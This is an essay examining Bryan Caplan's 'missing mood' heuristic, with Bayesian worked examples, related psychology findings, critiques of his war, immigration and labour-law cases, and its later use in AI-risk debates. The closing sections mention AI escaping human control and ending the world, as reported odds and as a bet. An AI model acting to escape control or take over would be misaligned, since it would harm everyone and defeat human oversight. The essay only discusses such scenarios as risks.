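# The missing mood: Bryan Caplan's test for arguments that ignore costs

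## How the test began and how it is meant to work (2015)

A missing mood is an emotion that reasonable people who hold a view would be expected to show, but that its actual holders do not. Usually the emotion is regret about the view's downsides. For example, someone who wants to shut a town's only factory because it poisons the river ought to feel bad about the lost jobs. If they don't seem to, a listener may wonder how carefully they thought about the proposal. The economist Bryan Caplan turned this suspicion into a rule of thumb for deciding whom to trust. The rule later became common among rationalists and effective altruists (two overlapping communities, one devoted to better reasoning and the other to doing good as effectively as possible), and spread from there to arguments about AI.

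Caplan is a libertarian who teaches at George Mason University and is best known for the book *The Myth of the Rational Voter*. He set out the test in December 2015 in "The Meaning of Mood", a short post on Econlib's economics blog, EconLog. A month later, Caplan (2016) named the test in *The missing moods* and applied it to military hawks, immigration restrictionists and supporters of labor regulation.

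### Cowen's complaint and Caplan's reply

Caplan's 2015 post argued against Tyler Cowen, a fellow economist at George Mason who had warned for years about what he called mood affiliation. Cowen defined it in *The fallacy of mood affiliation* (2011), on his blog Marginal Revolution, as choosing a mood first, often optimism or pessimism, and then collecting views that match it. People who do this hold opinions that are correlated when they should be independent. One of his examples was people who see that air and water have become cleaner and therefore dismiss well-grounded accounts of particular environmental problems. Another was people who see a political war on the poor and therefore refuse to consider any analysis that blames some of the problems of the poor on the poor themselves.

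In a reply on Econlib that same month, Caplan wrote that he had learned over lunch that Cowen had him in mind in the first example. He admitted feeling an urgent need to counter pessimism, but he thought the feeling had a basis. He argued that humanity has come through so many predicted disasters that real ones must be very rare, so the record supports a cheerful presumption. Commenters immediately objected that only survivors are around to consult such a record. That is a good objection, but it concerns whether this particular mood fits the evidence, not Caplan's more general point that a mood can come from evidence.

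The two clashed again in July 2013, over whether pundits should bet on their predictions. Cowen accused two supporters of betting, Alex Tabarrok and Robin Hanson, of mood affiliation, partly because of Tabarrok's blunt language. Caplan replied on Econlib that they were defending a single proposition, not a set of views chosen to suit a mood. He also asked, with some exasperation, how anyone could call work frivolous without facing the same charge. He had a point, because if every strong tone counts as mood affiliation, the term no longer describes an error.

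A third economist, David Henderson, questioned the definition on Econlib (2019). He wrote that people rarely choose their moods, which mostly arise from the views they hold and the facts they think they see. Henderson meant this as a correction to Cowen, but Caplan's test depends on something like it being true, because an outsider can infer a person's beliefs from a mood only if those beliefs helped produce it.

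In "The Meaning of Mood", Caplan granted that mood affiliation is a pervasive problem but said that Cowen had missed half the story: "some moods are symptoms of error, and others are symptoms of accuracy." His first examples were that people trust a calm speaker more than a hysterical one, and more readily believe someone who discusses alleged war crimes somberly than someone who is flippant about them. Caplan added that he had never bothered to investigate Holocaust denial, largely because the deniers he had met found genocide hilarious.

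The deniers' laughter reveals a motive, which is a good reason to doubt them whatever one thinks about moods in general. The rule about calm speakers is much weaker. One of the post's first commenters, M Larsen, pointed out that a person who calmly reports that your house is on fire is less believable for being calm. So calm is not in itself a sign of reliability. The test should be whether the mood fits the claim, which is how Caplan's main example works.

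### Four moods about fossil fuels

Caplan took it from *The Moral Case for Fossil Fuels*, a book by Alex Epstein, who defends the oil, gas and coal industries. Epstein asked readers to imagine that fossil fuels pose a major danger. In that case, he wrote, the energy that runs civilization would have a tragic flaw, and the proper reaction would be sorrow. People would feel grateful to the companies for what they had done, accept that years of hardship lay ahead, and commit to the best alternatives, by which he meant hydroelectric and nuclear power.

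Caplan described four moods that a reasonable opponent of fossil fuels would have. Such a person would be sad that a crucial resource has terrible side effects, and grateful for the wonders it made possible. They would be resigned to giving up many of those wonders, and determined to save as many as possible with the best available substitutes. Caplan wrote that an opponent who shows none of these moods is probably unreasonable, and that if virtually every opponent lacks them, the whole movement probably is too.

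The list comes from an interested party, and readers who replied within the first few days found most of its faults. A commenter signing as lemmy caution copied out the four moods with "chattel slavery" in place of fossil fuels, which made the gratitude for past wonders grotesque. Two others answered that slavery was evil in itself, while fossil fuels are bad only for their effects. That answer defends the example, but it makes the right mood depend on whether one thinks the thing is wrong in itself or only for its effects, and some environmentalists do think damage to nature is wrong in itself. Caplan knew this. Ten months earlier, in an exchange with Epstein on Econlib (2015), he had placed people on a scale between caring about the environment for the sake of humans and caring about it for its own sake, and had offered "85% humanist, 15% naturist" as one possible position. Someone far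 enough toward the second end would feel little gratitude to an oil company and could still be right about the climate.

Larsen, another reader, argued that the moods had worn off. The dangers had been known for decades, so a reasonable person would have moved on from sadness to frustration. Dan Miller said that three of the four moods were common among environmentalists, and that it would be bizarre to expect gratitude from people facing an organized campaign to deny the harm. ThomasH objected on economic grounds that decisions about emissions concern the next ton of carbon dioxide, and that thankfulness for past tons has no bearing on them.

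The determination to find substitutes holds up best. Hazel Meade, who defended Caplan through most of the thread, compared activists who oppose nuclear power to someone who screams that the house is on fire but insists on using buckets when a fire hose is available. Miller replied that solar, wind and efficiency were by then cheaper ways to cut emissions. Evidence can settle this dispute about costs, but the dispute is about what people do and advocate, and hardly about their moods.

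### From mood to credibility, and from credibility to truth

Caplan stated the inference in two steps: "Appropriate mood suggests credibility. Credibility suggests truth."

1. Take a position and work out what a reasonable person who held it would feel.
2. Look at what the people who hold it seem to feel.
3. If the two differ, lower your estimate of how reasonable those people are.
4. Since unreasonable people are less often right, lower your estimate that the position is true.

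Caplan hedged this more than some of his later readers have. He wrote that a missing mood is a reason for suspicion but does not mean that the speaker is wrong. He called the test a "fallible heuristic", a rule of thumb for people who lack the time or expertise to check the claim itself. He advised anyone who can check it to "review the facts and forget the moods."

Caplan gave no numbers for how suspicious a listener should be, but Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how the two links combine. Suppose, using figures invented for illustration, that half of a policy's advocates are careful thinkers and half are careless. Careful advocates fail to express regret about the costs 30% of the time, and careless ones 80% of the time. Careful advocates are right 70% of the time, and careless ones 50%. Before considering an advocate's mood,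 a listener should therefore give the advocate's claim a 60% chance of being true.

Now an advocate speaks and shows no regret. The chance that this advocate is careful becomes

(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.15 / 0.55 ≈ 27%

and the chance that the claim is true becomes

(0.27 × 0.7) + (0.73 × 0.5) ≈ 55%.

The second step assumes that silence is evidence about the claim only because it is evidence about the speaker. The listener's probability that the speaker is careful falls from 50% to 27%, while the probability that the claim is true falls by only about five points. Silence is 2.7 times as likely from a careless advocate as from a careful one, but only 1.2 times as likely when the claim is false as when it is true. It is weaker evidence about the claim than about the speaker because careless people are often right.

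Even if silence *proved* that the speaker was careless, the claim would still have a 50% chance of being true, because careless advocates are right half the time in this example. The same limit applies to what Caplan wrote about whole movements. Finding that nearly every member lacks the proper mood can make a listener surer that the movement is careless, though by less than the number of such members would suggest, because members copy each other's tone. It cannot lower the chance that the claim is true below 50%.

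The assumption that 30% of careful advocates show no regret is also open to question. A commenter called mk argued that nobody can predict the proper "emotion-cocktail" for a belief without a far better theory of the mind than anyone has, and doubted that a hundred people picked at random would agree on one. Another, Tyle, noted that many environmentalists seemed angry and resentful, and asked whether this was because they were arguing in bad faith or because their opponents were. Careful advocates, then, may also show no regret most of the time. If the figure for them is 70% instead of 30%, silence lowers the chance that the claim is true only from 60% to 59%, which is too little to make the test worth applying.

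### What psychologists have found

Caplan ended the post by asking readers for the best psychological research on the correlation between mood and accuracy. Three findings are relevant, but none tests his heuristic directly. A direct test would need judges to rate how much regret advocates showed about the costs of their policies, and someone to check the advocates' claims later against what happened.

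Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto, psychologists at the University of California, Irvine, come closest to explaining why regret would be missing. In their 2013 study, 1,567 visitors to the research website yourmorals.org considered capital punishment, the forceful interrogation of terrorism suspects, embryonic stem cell research and the promotion of condoms in sex education. According to Pacific Standard's *Red ‘Facts,’ Blue ‘Facts’*, participants rated from one to seven how wrong they thought each practice was even if it achieved its aims, and then estimated its costs and benefits. The two judgments need not be related, but the more wrong people thought condom education was in itself, the less they believed that condoms prevent pregnancy and disease.

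Liu and Ditto ran an experiment to rule out the possibility that these people had looked at the consequences first and drawn their moral views from them. They describe it in a later chapter with Wojcik, *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*. Participants read an essay that argued either that capital punishment is inherently moral or that it is inherently immoral, and that did not mention deterrence or wrongful convictions. The essays changed both their moral views and their factual beliefs. Those who came to see executions as more immoral also came to believe that executions prevent less crime and kill more innocent people.

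This is motivated reasoning, in which people reach the conclusion they wanted and then find arguments for it. It gives Caplan's first link a mechanism, because advocates who have convinced themselves that there are no costs have nothing to regret. But the pattern appeared on all four issues and, as the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* stressed, among liberals as well as conservatives, though somewhat more strongly among conservatives. If nearly everyone plays down the costs of what they favor, people who are right do it too, and a lack of regret does little to distinguish them from people who are wrong. Liu and Ditto also measured beliefs, not emotions, and did not check whether those beliefs were accurate.

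In 2005 the psychologist Philip Tetlock published a long study of how accurately experts make predictions. He recruited 284 experts, by the count of the Long Now Foundation (2007), and collected some 28,000 forecasts about politics and economics over almost two decades. The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing. Dan Gardner and Tetlock write in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011) that the experts who beat that average drew on many sources, spoke in probabilities and often said "however", while the worse group relied on one big idea and tended to say "moreover". Tetlock called the first group foxes and the second hedgehogs. According to Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, the best foxes' predictions explained about 20% of the variation in outcomes, and the worst hedgehogs' explained less than 7%.

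This is the most encouraging result for Caplan, since it means that a listener can learn something about accuracy from how an expert argues. A newer and larger analysis, *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022), used software to score the written reasons that people gave in forecasting tournaments. Engaging with opposing views correlated with accuracy at .20 among 485 forecasters, and at .28 in a second set of 1,948 yearly records. Giving many reasons for one side correlated less strongly with accuracy in the first group, at .11.

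These correlations are modest. The invented gap in the worked example, 70% against 50%, amounts to a correlation of about .20 between being careful and being right on a single claim. Karvetski and colleagues' .20 is based on averages over about 57 questions per person, which removes much of the luck, so the real link for a single claim is probably weaker than the invented one. They also mostly scored content. Their closest measure of mood was tentativeness, the use of words such as "maybe" and "perhaps", which correlated with accuracy at .17 in the first group and at .03, indistinguishable from zero, in the second. An advocate can list every cost of a policy in a flat voice, and on this evidence the list would be a better sign of accuracy than the tone.

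One of Caplan's commenters, Paul, raised "depressive realism", the theory that depressed people see the world more accurately because they lack the usual rosy bias. The theory comes from experiments that Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson published in 1979, in which people judged how much control they had over a light. *Sadder ≠ Wiser* (Dev, Moore and colleagues, 2022) was a preregistered attempt to reproduce the effect with 246 online workers and 134 students. In each of forty rounds, participants chose whether to press a button and saw whether a light came on. They then estimated how much control they had. Online workers with more depressive symptoms overestimated their control. Among the students, symptoms predicted no particular bias, according to InsideHook's *Sadly, Depression Might Not Make You More Realistic*. Alloy objected that the team had repeated only one of the four original experiments,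 the one with the least robust result.

The theory was already in doubt before that. A 2012 review by Moore and Fresco, which *Testing for depressive realism in a clinically depressed sample* summarizes, pooled the earlier studies and found almost no difference between depressed and other people (.07 of a standard deviation). But in a 2018 experiment, *Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control*, mildly depressed volunteers showed less illusion of control than others, though the result was barely statistically significant (p = .047).

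Caplan's test doesn't depend on depressive realism. He claimed only that a person who believes something sad should be sad about it, not that gloomy people see better in general. The failure of depressive realism does rule out trusting the sadder of two speakers regardless of the subject. Where the effect does appear, mood may not cause it. *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect* offers the explanation that depressed participants press the button less often and so see fewer of the coincidences between press and light that mislead other participants.

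## War, immigration and labour law: Caplan's examples and their critics

Caplan's January 2016 post applied the test to three positions that he rejects. For each one, he wrote a short speech that a reasonable supporter might give, then described how supporters actually talk. The speeches spell out what Caplan thought was missing. They also show that a supporter would have to accept some of his own view before feeling the proper mood, and more of it with each example.

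### War

Caplan started with hawks, people who readily support going to war. Modern wars nearly always kill many innocent people, he wrote, and if we held governments to the standards we apply to individuals, these killings would be manslaughter or murder. He accepted that war might still be the right choice, but thought a reasonable hawk would feel sorrow and keep looking for a peaceful way out. His imagined hawk has done "painstaking research on all the available options" and regretfully concludes that killing thousands of civilians will prevent something worse, even after allowing for how wrong hawks' past predictions have been.

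Caplan had never met a hawk who talked like this, and knew of none in public life. He wrote that the usual moods were anger and machismo. His example was Ted Cruz, the Texas senator then running for president, who had threatened the Islamic State by saying he didn't know if sand could "glow in the dark" but Americans were going to find out. When Caplan raised civilian deaths with hawks he knew, they appealed to the enemy's collective guilt and sometimes laughed.

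Joseph Hertzlinger, the first reader to reply on Econlib, suggested that hawks may hide their sympathy deliberately. Many of them, he said, believe that the enemy puts its own people in harm's way and counts on Western sympathy to prevent an attack. If so, showing sorrow rewards the tactic, and pretending to have no sympathy might discourage it. He cited declines in hunger strikes in Ireland and suicide bombings in Israel after the governments acted hard-hearted, though he admitted to "a certain lack of a control group". Another reader, Sieben, suggested that anger and machismo help people win fights and that mixed feelings hinder them. Phil thought that public figures choose their moods so strategically that the moods are often more noise than signal.

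These readers need to show only that careful hawks think looking tough deters people, whether or not it does, because those hawks will then hide their sorrow too. If 70% of them do, as in the worked example, silence lowers the chance that the claim is true by only about one percentage point. A senator's campaign joke is therefore very poor evidence about whether a particular war is wise.

The private laughter is better evidence because deterrence can't explain it. No enemy is listening when an economist raises civilian deaths with an acquaintance. However, Caplan didn't say how many hawks he had in mind, and people who enjoy arguing with a pacifist may not be typical hawks. The test works best on what people say when they aren't trying to impress anyone, which most listeners rarely hear.

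War is still Caplan's best example, because almost nobody disputes the harm it does, and that harm calls for some sorrow on nearly any view of the war. Hawks may blame the enemy for the deaths, but few deny that bombs kill civilians, and fewer still would say that the children killed share any collective guilt.

### Immigration

Caplan's second case was the immigration restrictionist. He wrote that moving from a poor country to a rich one is an almost foolproof way out of poverty because the same worker produces more in the rich country, and that migrants therefore generally create the extra wealth they consume. In his view, a reasonable restrictionist would feel anguish that such an opportunity "must go to waste", and pity for the billions who suffer for having the wrong parents. In the speech Caplan wrote for this person, the restrictionist calls the economic and humanitarian case for immigration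 "awesome", then says that careful study has found even larger costs, which are hard to see with the naked eye.

Caplan had met a couple of restrictionists who expressed this mood in private and had read a few who did so in public. He said that the standard moods were anger and xenophobia, and that mainstream restrictionists looked for the most horrific immigrants they could find to justify harsh treatment of all the others.

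But the speech has the restrictionist agree with most of what Caplan believes about immigration. A reader raised this objection in reply to *On missing moods and tradeoffs*, a 2023 post by Effective Altruism Forum user Lizka. The reader asked why restrictionists would feel anguish if they don't believe that open borders would end poverty.

In 2019 Caplan debated someone who disagrees with him in this way, the Harvard economist George Borjas. Caplan writes in *The Borjas-Caplan Immigration Debate* that Borjas mostly argued that immigration *research* is bad, so experts barely know more than the average person. Someone who believes this should still feel a little regret, since the gains might be real, but it is too much to ask them to feel anguish over gains they think nobody has managed to measure.

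Caplan's dispute with Mark Krikorian, who runs a think tank that favors lower immigration, was about values. Caplan asked him how many foreigners one would have to be able to save before choosing them over a single American. Krikorian called this "another meaningless hypothetical". Caplan was right to insist that it was meaningful, because the answer determines how much regret a restrictionist should feel. Suppose, with invented figures, that keeping out one migrant costs that migrant $15,000 a year and saves natives $500. Someone who counts everyone equally should find this appalling. But someone who counts a foreigner's dollar as a native's cent would weigh a $150 loss against a $500 gain and have little to be anguished about. One can find that weighting repugnant, as Caplan surely would, but it isn't a mistake in reasoning, and the lack of anguish follows from it.

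So the speech fits only a person who accepts the gains in full, counts foreigners nearly as much as natives, and believes that hidden costs outweigh the gains. Few people hold all three views, so it's not surprising that Caplan had met only a couple who do. Their rarity is little evidence of how carefully other restrictionists think.

Another Econlib reader, Jeff, doubted that most people are capable of the mood. He wrote that people care more about those close to them and grow numb to common suffering. He also pointed out that Caplan's own posts in favor of open borders rarely sounded anguished, even though billions of people were still unable to emigrate. If a lack of anguish counts against restrictionists, it ought to count against Caplan too. The more sensible conclusion is that people who write about a subject for years don't stay anguished about it.

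In a more recent comment on Caplan's Substack copy of the post, a reader defended the anger. They asked, if immigration has the "larger offsetting costs" that Caplan's imagined restrictionist describes, what mood is appropriate for the people who bear them. This is a fair defense of anger but not of xenophobia, because hostility to foreigners reveals a motive, as the Holocaust deniers' laughter did.

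### Labor regulation

The third example, labour law, is the weakest. Caplan argued that regulation can't be the main reason employers treat workers decently, since most workers already get better conditions than the law requires. Regulation also has an obvious downside, because employers who must treat workers better have less reason to hire them. A reasonable supporter would therefore be humble about the size of the gains and amazed that there are any. Caplan has this supporter say that the job losses are, "strangely", small, and that the evidence is strong enough to overcome an initial presumption that they would be serious.

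Caplan found this mood essentially nonexistent among non-economists and rare among economists who favor regulation. He gave the economists credit for taking the job losses seriously enough to measure them, then added in a footnote, "But not seriously enough." It bothered him that they didn't sound surprised when the law of demand, which says that people buy less of something when its price rises, failed exactly where they hoped it would.

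An Econlib reader called Vladimir accused Caplan of begging the question, or assuming what is in dispute. He was objecting to the whole post, but his charge is strongest against the minimum wage example. Whether small job losses are surprising depends on how labor markets work, and economists on the two sides disagree about that. In the simplest model, where many employers compete for workers, a minimum wage above the going rate always reduces employment. Textbooks also describe an employer with few rivals. To attract one more worker, this employer has to raise pay for all its workers, so it hires fewer people than it otherwise would. Under a moderate minimum wage, it must pay everyone that rate anyway, so hiring another worker no longer raises the pay of the rest, and employment can rise. An economist who thinks that many employers are in this position has no reason to be amazed by small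 job losses.

Ryan Miller had made a similar point about environmentalists on Econlib a month earlier. People who already distrusted fossil fuel companies, because of pollution or injuries to workers, were not surprised to learn about climate change. Their reaction revealed their philosophy, which an observer probably knew already, but gave no further evidence about the climate.

Caplan's defenders reply that studies may find small job losses either because the losses really are small or because the losses are large and the studies are cherry-picked or badly done. They argue that people who wanted to know the truth would notice how odd the result was and want to understand it, while people who chose the policy first and looked for evidence later would treat the studies as an afterthought. In their view, when supporters show no curiosity, the second explanation becomes more likely.

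A lack of curiosity about a convenient result is indeed a bad sign, whatever one thinks about the minimum wage. But the argument also depends on the result being so odd that any smart person would be struck by it, which is the assumption in dispute. The economists Caplan criticized were curious, since by his own account they had tried to measure the losses. They lacked only a tone of surprise, and an economist who read the first such study twenty years ago would no longer sound surprised. The point about convenience applies to Caplan too, because a libertarian who concludes that regulation hurts workers has also found what he hoped to find. On labor regulation, the critics have the stronger argument.

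### Whose mood is missing?

Vladimir also showed how easily one can turn the test against anti-communists. A reasonable anti-communist, he wrote, would presumably have to express sorrow and anguish about giving up on perfect equality and social justice. He called the whole approach a dishonest debating tactic. Mark V Anderson accepted the example. He replied that Marxist ideals had always sounded great to him, and the problem was that they don't work.

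Anderson's reply is consistent, but the example still counts against the test. Many anti-communists showed contempt or anger and no sorrow, and they were right about the Soviet economy. A listener in 1950 who trusted them less because of their mood would have ended up with a less accurate view of it.

Adam Casey objected more broadly that all of Caplan's examples amount to saying that an opponent's policy has dramatic downsides and that the opponent ought to feel sad about them. But nobody proposes a policy they think has dramatic downsides. Casey asked Caplan to consider how nervous a supporter of open borders should be about the collapse of Western civilization. Caplan wasn't nervous, because he didn't think the risk was serious, and if he had, he wouldn't have supported open borders.

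This goes too far, because people support wars, amputations and quarantines while knowing that they do harm. Casey was right that advocates seldom see grave costs in their own policies, but Caplan could reply that this is what makes him suspicious. Advocates who see no costs may have convinced themselves that there are none, through the kind of motivated reasoning that Liu and Ditto found. But to tell these advocates from those who looked for costs and found few, an outsider must already know how large the costs are, and so doesn't need the test.

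Caplan's own "Mellow Heuristic" poses a further problem. In a separate post, reprinted on his Substack, Bet On It, he recommended looking at how emotional each side is and assuming that the less emotional side is right. He reasoned that emotion drowns out clear thinking, and that people who spend their time emoting probably lack better evidence. He admitted that the rule would favor Hannibal Lecter in a debate with one of his traumatized victims. One reader added that officials are often calm because the consequences fall on someone else.

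A person can follow both rules by being sorrowful and quiet, but anguish is harder to reconcile with mellowness. A restrictionist who spoke with real anguish would lose points under the Mellow Heuristic, and one who stayed calm would lose points for the missing mood. A listener who dislikes restrictionists can therefore always find a rule to use against them.

Caplan also applied the test to his own side. He is a pacifist, and he wrote that many avowed pacifists actively sympathize with the evil regimes they don't want to fight. He thinks libertarian policies are great for the truly poor, but he had often heard libertarians sneer at the poor in private. (One reader, Brandon Berg, doubted this, saying he had never heard a libertarian blame the people of North Korea for their poverty.) Caplan called both moods "bona fide reasons" to distrust pacifists and libertarians.

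Caplan was honest to include these faults, but he conceded little by doing so. Both belong to other pacifists and other libertarians, and he didn't say that they had made him any less sure of either view. He also used milder language for them. He treated the moods on his own side as reasons for other people to distrust the messenger, but he called the hawks' mood "a strong reason to think" that their view is false.

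That phrase is stronger than the argument supports. In December Caplan had called the test a fallible heuristic, and in the worked example a silent advocate's claim still had a 55% chance of being true. To lower that to 30%, with the other numbers unchanged, careless advocates would have to be right only 15% of the time. This might be true of war, if most proposed wars are bad ideas. But then the listener should have given the claim a 42.5% chance, not 60%, before noticing anyone's mood, so more of the doubt would come from the record of past wars than from the hawk's manner.

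Caplan reprinted his "missing mood" essay in 2023 in *Voters as Mad Scientists*, part of an eight-volume series of what he considers his best essays. A month after the book came out, Knight (2023), in *What War Hawks Would Sound Like If They Weren't Psychopaths*, quoted the passage about hawks on the Libertarian Institute's website, adding only the title. Caplan had written that hawks' moods make them less reliable, but that this doesn't mean they are wrong. Nothing in the passage supports the title's diagnosis of hawks as psychopaths.

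### Repairs

Another Econlib reader, James, offered the simplest repair, though he may not have meant it as one. He argued that conservatives should be angrier than liberals when police officers misbehave, because law and order matters more to them, and that liberals should be angrier when people who could work collect welfare, because the money was meant for the poor. He thought the opposite happens. Other readers disagreed about the facts. Eugine_Nier said that conservatives do get angry when the misconduct is genuine, and Eric Hammer answered that he had seen remarkably little interest from them in police departments that break the law on reporting shootings. But James's method avoids the charge of begging the question, because he based the expected mood on what the advocates say they value, while Caplan based it on his own values.

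Caplan becomes suspicious when he notices a missing mood. Some rationalists have suggested starting with a suspicion that something is wrong with an argument, then looking for a missing mood to find out what. Someone who distrusts Krikorian's case for restriction, for instance, might notice that he never seems to regret what migrants lose, and then ask how much he thinks foreigners count. This gets to the real disagreement quickly. But the missing mood can't also be evidence that Krikorian is wrong, because the listener looked for it only after deciding to distrust him, and would never have checked the speakers they liked.

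Lizka's post is mostly about applying the test to oneself. A person who feels no sadness about a trade-off, Lizka wrote, may have lost track of something important. For example, Lizka often wants more transparency in organizations, but when simply rallying for it can forget that it takes time, carries risks and keeps other good things from happening. Thinking about those costs has sometimes changed Lizka's mind completely. The test works better here than when people aim it at opponents, because Lizka could check the suspicion by thinking again. Lizka is less careful about other people. On immigration, Lizka turns Caplan's example into the claim that a restrictionist without the proper anguish is "probably just ~xenophobic", which ignores what Borjas would say.

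Lizka also passed on a colleague's explanation of why people who trust each other may not express regret. If Lizka told a brother about possibly skipping their mother's birthday, and kept stressing how much their mother mattered, the brother would be confused, because he already knew that. Members of a movement talk mostly to friends, so even careful members may leave out their regrets.

Writing the costs down doesn't require guessing at anyone's feelings. Some rationalists have done this by stating a position twice, first as its supporters usually put it and then with the costs included. Supporters of banning dangerous products usually tell a story about a poor mother who buys a quack remedy and dies. In the second version, they admit that the ban also stops well-informed adults from improving their own lives, say they accept this to protect everyone else, and hope that insurance and private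 inspectors could one day protect buyers with fewer rules. An opponent can respond to the second version by asking how many informed buyers lose out, or whether private inspection would already work.

Apart from a few words such as "regretfully" and "tragically", Caplan's own speeches consist of claims about research, alternatives and past errors. A hawk could read them out in a flat voice without losing anything that matters to the decision.

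The first reader to reply to Lizka liked the idea of missing moods but had found that raising it in conversation could feel like "demanding you are required to be sad" for the speaker's own comfort. It also assumed that both people had the same values. The reader thought it was also fine to feel good about having made the right call. Another reader pointed out that effective altruists had learned not to agonize each time they spent money on themselves instead of giving it away. They found it better to think hard once and set a budget they could feel good about. Someone who has done that will show no regret when spending within the budget, but may have weighed the costs more carefully than other shoppers.

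## People who say AI may kill everyone and seem calm (2021 to 2026)

Caplan thought hawks' lack of sorrow showed how carelessly they had reached their view, but he never doubted that they wanted their wars. In arguments about AI, people have instead mostly used the test to judge whether speakers believe what they say.

In a short blog post, *Musk's non-missing mood*, Luke Muehlhauser (2021), who worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote that he often noticed a "missing mood", a phrase he credited to Caplan, in machine learning researchers who gave a 5%, 15% or even 40% chance that AI would destroy human civilization within a few decades. Many didn't seem upset, and didn't seem to be doing anything about the danger.

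Muehlhauser contrasted them with Elon Musk. When the podcaster Joe Rogan asked about AI, Musk stared at the table, took a deep breath, and said he had tried for years to get people to slow AI down or regulate it, but nobody had listened. Muehlhauser disagreed with Musk on plenty of things, but he thought Musk felt the danger "in his bones".

The evidence about the researchers comes from Muehlhauser and his colleagues' private conversations, not from a survey. He didn't say how many people they spoke to or how many seemed calm. He did say that some researchers gave their odds only after discussion and argument. This supports him, because a person who names a number at the end of an argument may be conceding a point, and may not have thought about it since.

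Caplan treated a missing mood as evidence against the claim, but Muehlhauser takes the danger seriously, so he holds the calm against the researchers. A skeptic can use the same calm to argue that the experts don't believe their own odds, which makes the odds worthless. If the experts really don't believe them, a listener should ignore the odds, but the danger could still be larger or smaller than the experts said.

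### Why a believer might be calm

Robert, the first reader to reply to Muehlhauser, thought that each person has a nearly fixed level of anxiety. He thought terrible news raises it, but that even after a death sentence it returns to normal within weeks or months. His own case fit this view. He had young children and thought AI would very likely end their lives. He harangued everyone he knew about it until his wife got angry, then gave up and relaxed into what he called "hedonistic fatalism". Anyone who met him after that would have noticed a missing mood, even though he believed in the danger more firmly than Muehlhauser's researchers did.

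Another reader, Kaelthas, said that a person's chance of getting cancer in the next few decades is about as high as these odds, or higher, and that cancer is a worse way to die. The comparison is fair for personal fear. A 10% risk of death over ten years is about 1% a year, roughly what a sixty-year-old American faces from all causes, and most sixty-year-olds aren't visibly terrified. But the comparison doesn't explain why someone would feel no grief for everybody else. Kaelthas answered that most people only claim to care about humanity. If so, people who seem calm are indifferent, and they may still fully believe that AI could kill everyone.

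Rationalists who discussed the post raised further objections. Some said that people who are constantly grim become depressed, burn out and rarely do creative research, so safety researchers have good reason not to stay grim. One warned against concluding that people are insincere because you disagree with them, which is also the main complaint about Caplan's own examples. Another suggested that researchers do get upset at first, find nothing useful to do, and then build defenses against the feeling.

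The last explanation suits most people better than it suits AI researchers. As someone replied, researchers could stop doing AI research, switch to making AI safer, or at least help to raise the alarm. This is the best argument for Muehlhauser's view, but it is about what researchers do, and it would apply equally if they were visibly distressed and kept doing the same work.

Believers can be calm for many reasons, so calmness is at most weak evidence of disbelief. As an invented example, suppose that half of the researchers who give a 10% chance of catastrophe believe their own estimate, and that 80% of those believers seem calm, compared with 95% of the rest. Learning that a researcher seems calm would then lower the chance that they believe their estimate from 50% to 46%.

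Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, apply Caplan's test to the heads of AI companies. They do so, using his phrase, in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their example is Sam Altman's remark, made before he co-founded OpenAI, that AI would probably end the world but there would be great companies in the meantime. They find no grief, horror or desperate wish to prevent the disaster in it. They guess that some executives felt they would look foolish if they ignored the arguments about danger, so they repeated the conclusion and added a joke to seem unworried.

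This is plausible for a joke made in 2015, but the same page gives another explanation, that people in AI have grown used to the risk. Bridge engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious failure over fifty years, but Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, smiled in an interview while putting the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the field to anesthesiology, where doctors accepted a high death rate for decades and then cut it a hundredfold by adopting simple monitoring standards. Those doctors knew their patients were dying, so if AI researchers are like them, they believe the odds they give and are calm anyway.

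The page also quotes Yudkowsky's 2006 observation that people who would be horrified to hear that their child had cancer will discuss human extinction "with perfect calm". If people generally react to extinction this way, a person's calm doesn't show whether they expect it.

*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes a similar argument without using the phrase "missing mood", criticizing people in Silicon Valley for trading their odds of doom like baseball cards. It cites a 2022 survey of 738 people who attended two leading AI conferences, in which 48% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. The odds that Muehlhauser heard are therefore common, but nobody has measured how many of the people who give them are calm.

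### What Musk did next

Musk's case counts against judging people by their mood. In 2023 he founded xAI, which competes with other companies to build the most capable AI. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, he said in June 2025 that he had been "dragging my feet" because he didn't want to make *Terminator* real. Then he realized that AI was coming with or without him, and decided he would rather take part. He thought the result would probably be good for humanity, and if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it.

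By 2026 Elon Musk sounded even less troubled. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted him as saying that humans won't control something vastly more intelligent than they are. Musk was content with a future in which most intelligence is AI, ideally with humans still around. Mowshowitz added that xAI's former safety team had left, and that Musk had dismissed safety teams as powerless groups that exist to reassure outsiders.

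None of this shows that Musk was pretending when he talked to Rogan. He may have believed in the danger throughout and changed his mind only about whether anyone could stop it. But a listener who trusted him because he looked dejected would probably not have expected him to start another AI company.

### Savings and bets

If moods are unreliable, one can look at what people do with their money. Rationalists have argued about people who predict that civilization will collapse but have healthy retirement savings. Some said these people are betting against their stated belief, so there is no need to consider their mood. Others thought these people sincerely agreed that collapse was coming but had not thought through what it would mean for their own plans, and that the missing mood was a sign of this.

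The example works only against people who think disaster is very likely. Someone who puts the chance of doom at 10% still expects a 90% chance of needing a pension, and should save almost as much as anyone else. Most of the researchers Muehlhauser described could therefore have full retirement accounts without being inconsistent.

Caplan prefers bets, and in January 2017 he announced one with Yudkowsky on whether AI would end the world by 2030 (Caplan, 2017). He paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that isn't under human control has ended the world before January 1, 2030. If any biological humans are still on the surface of the Earth on that date, the world has not ended. Yudkowsky received his money first because nobody could collect winnings after the world ended.

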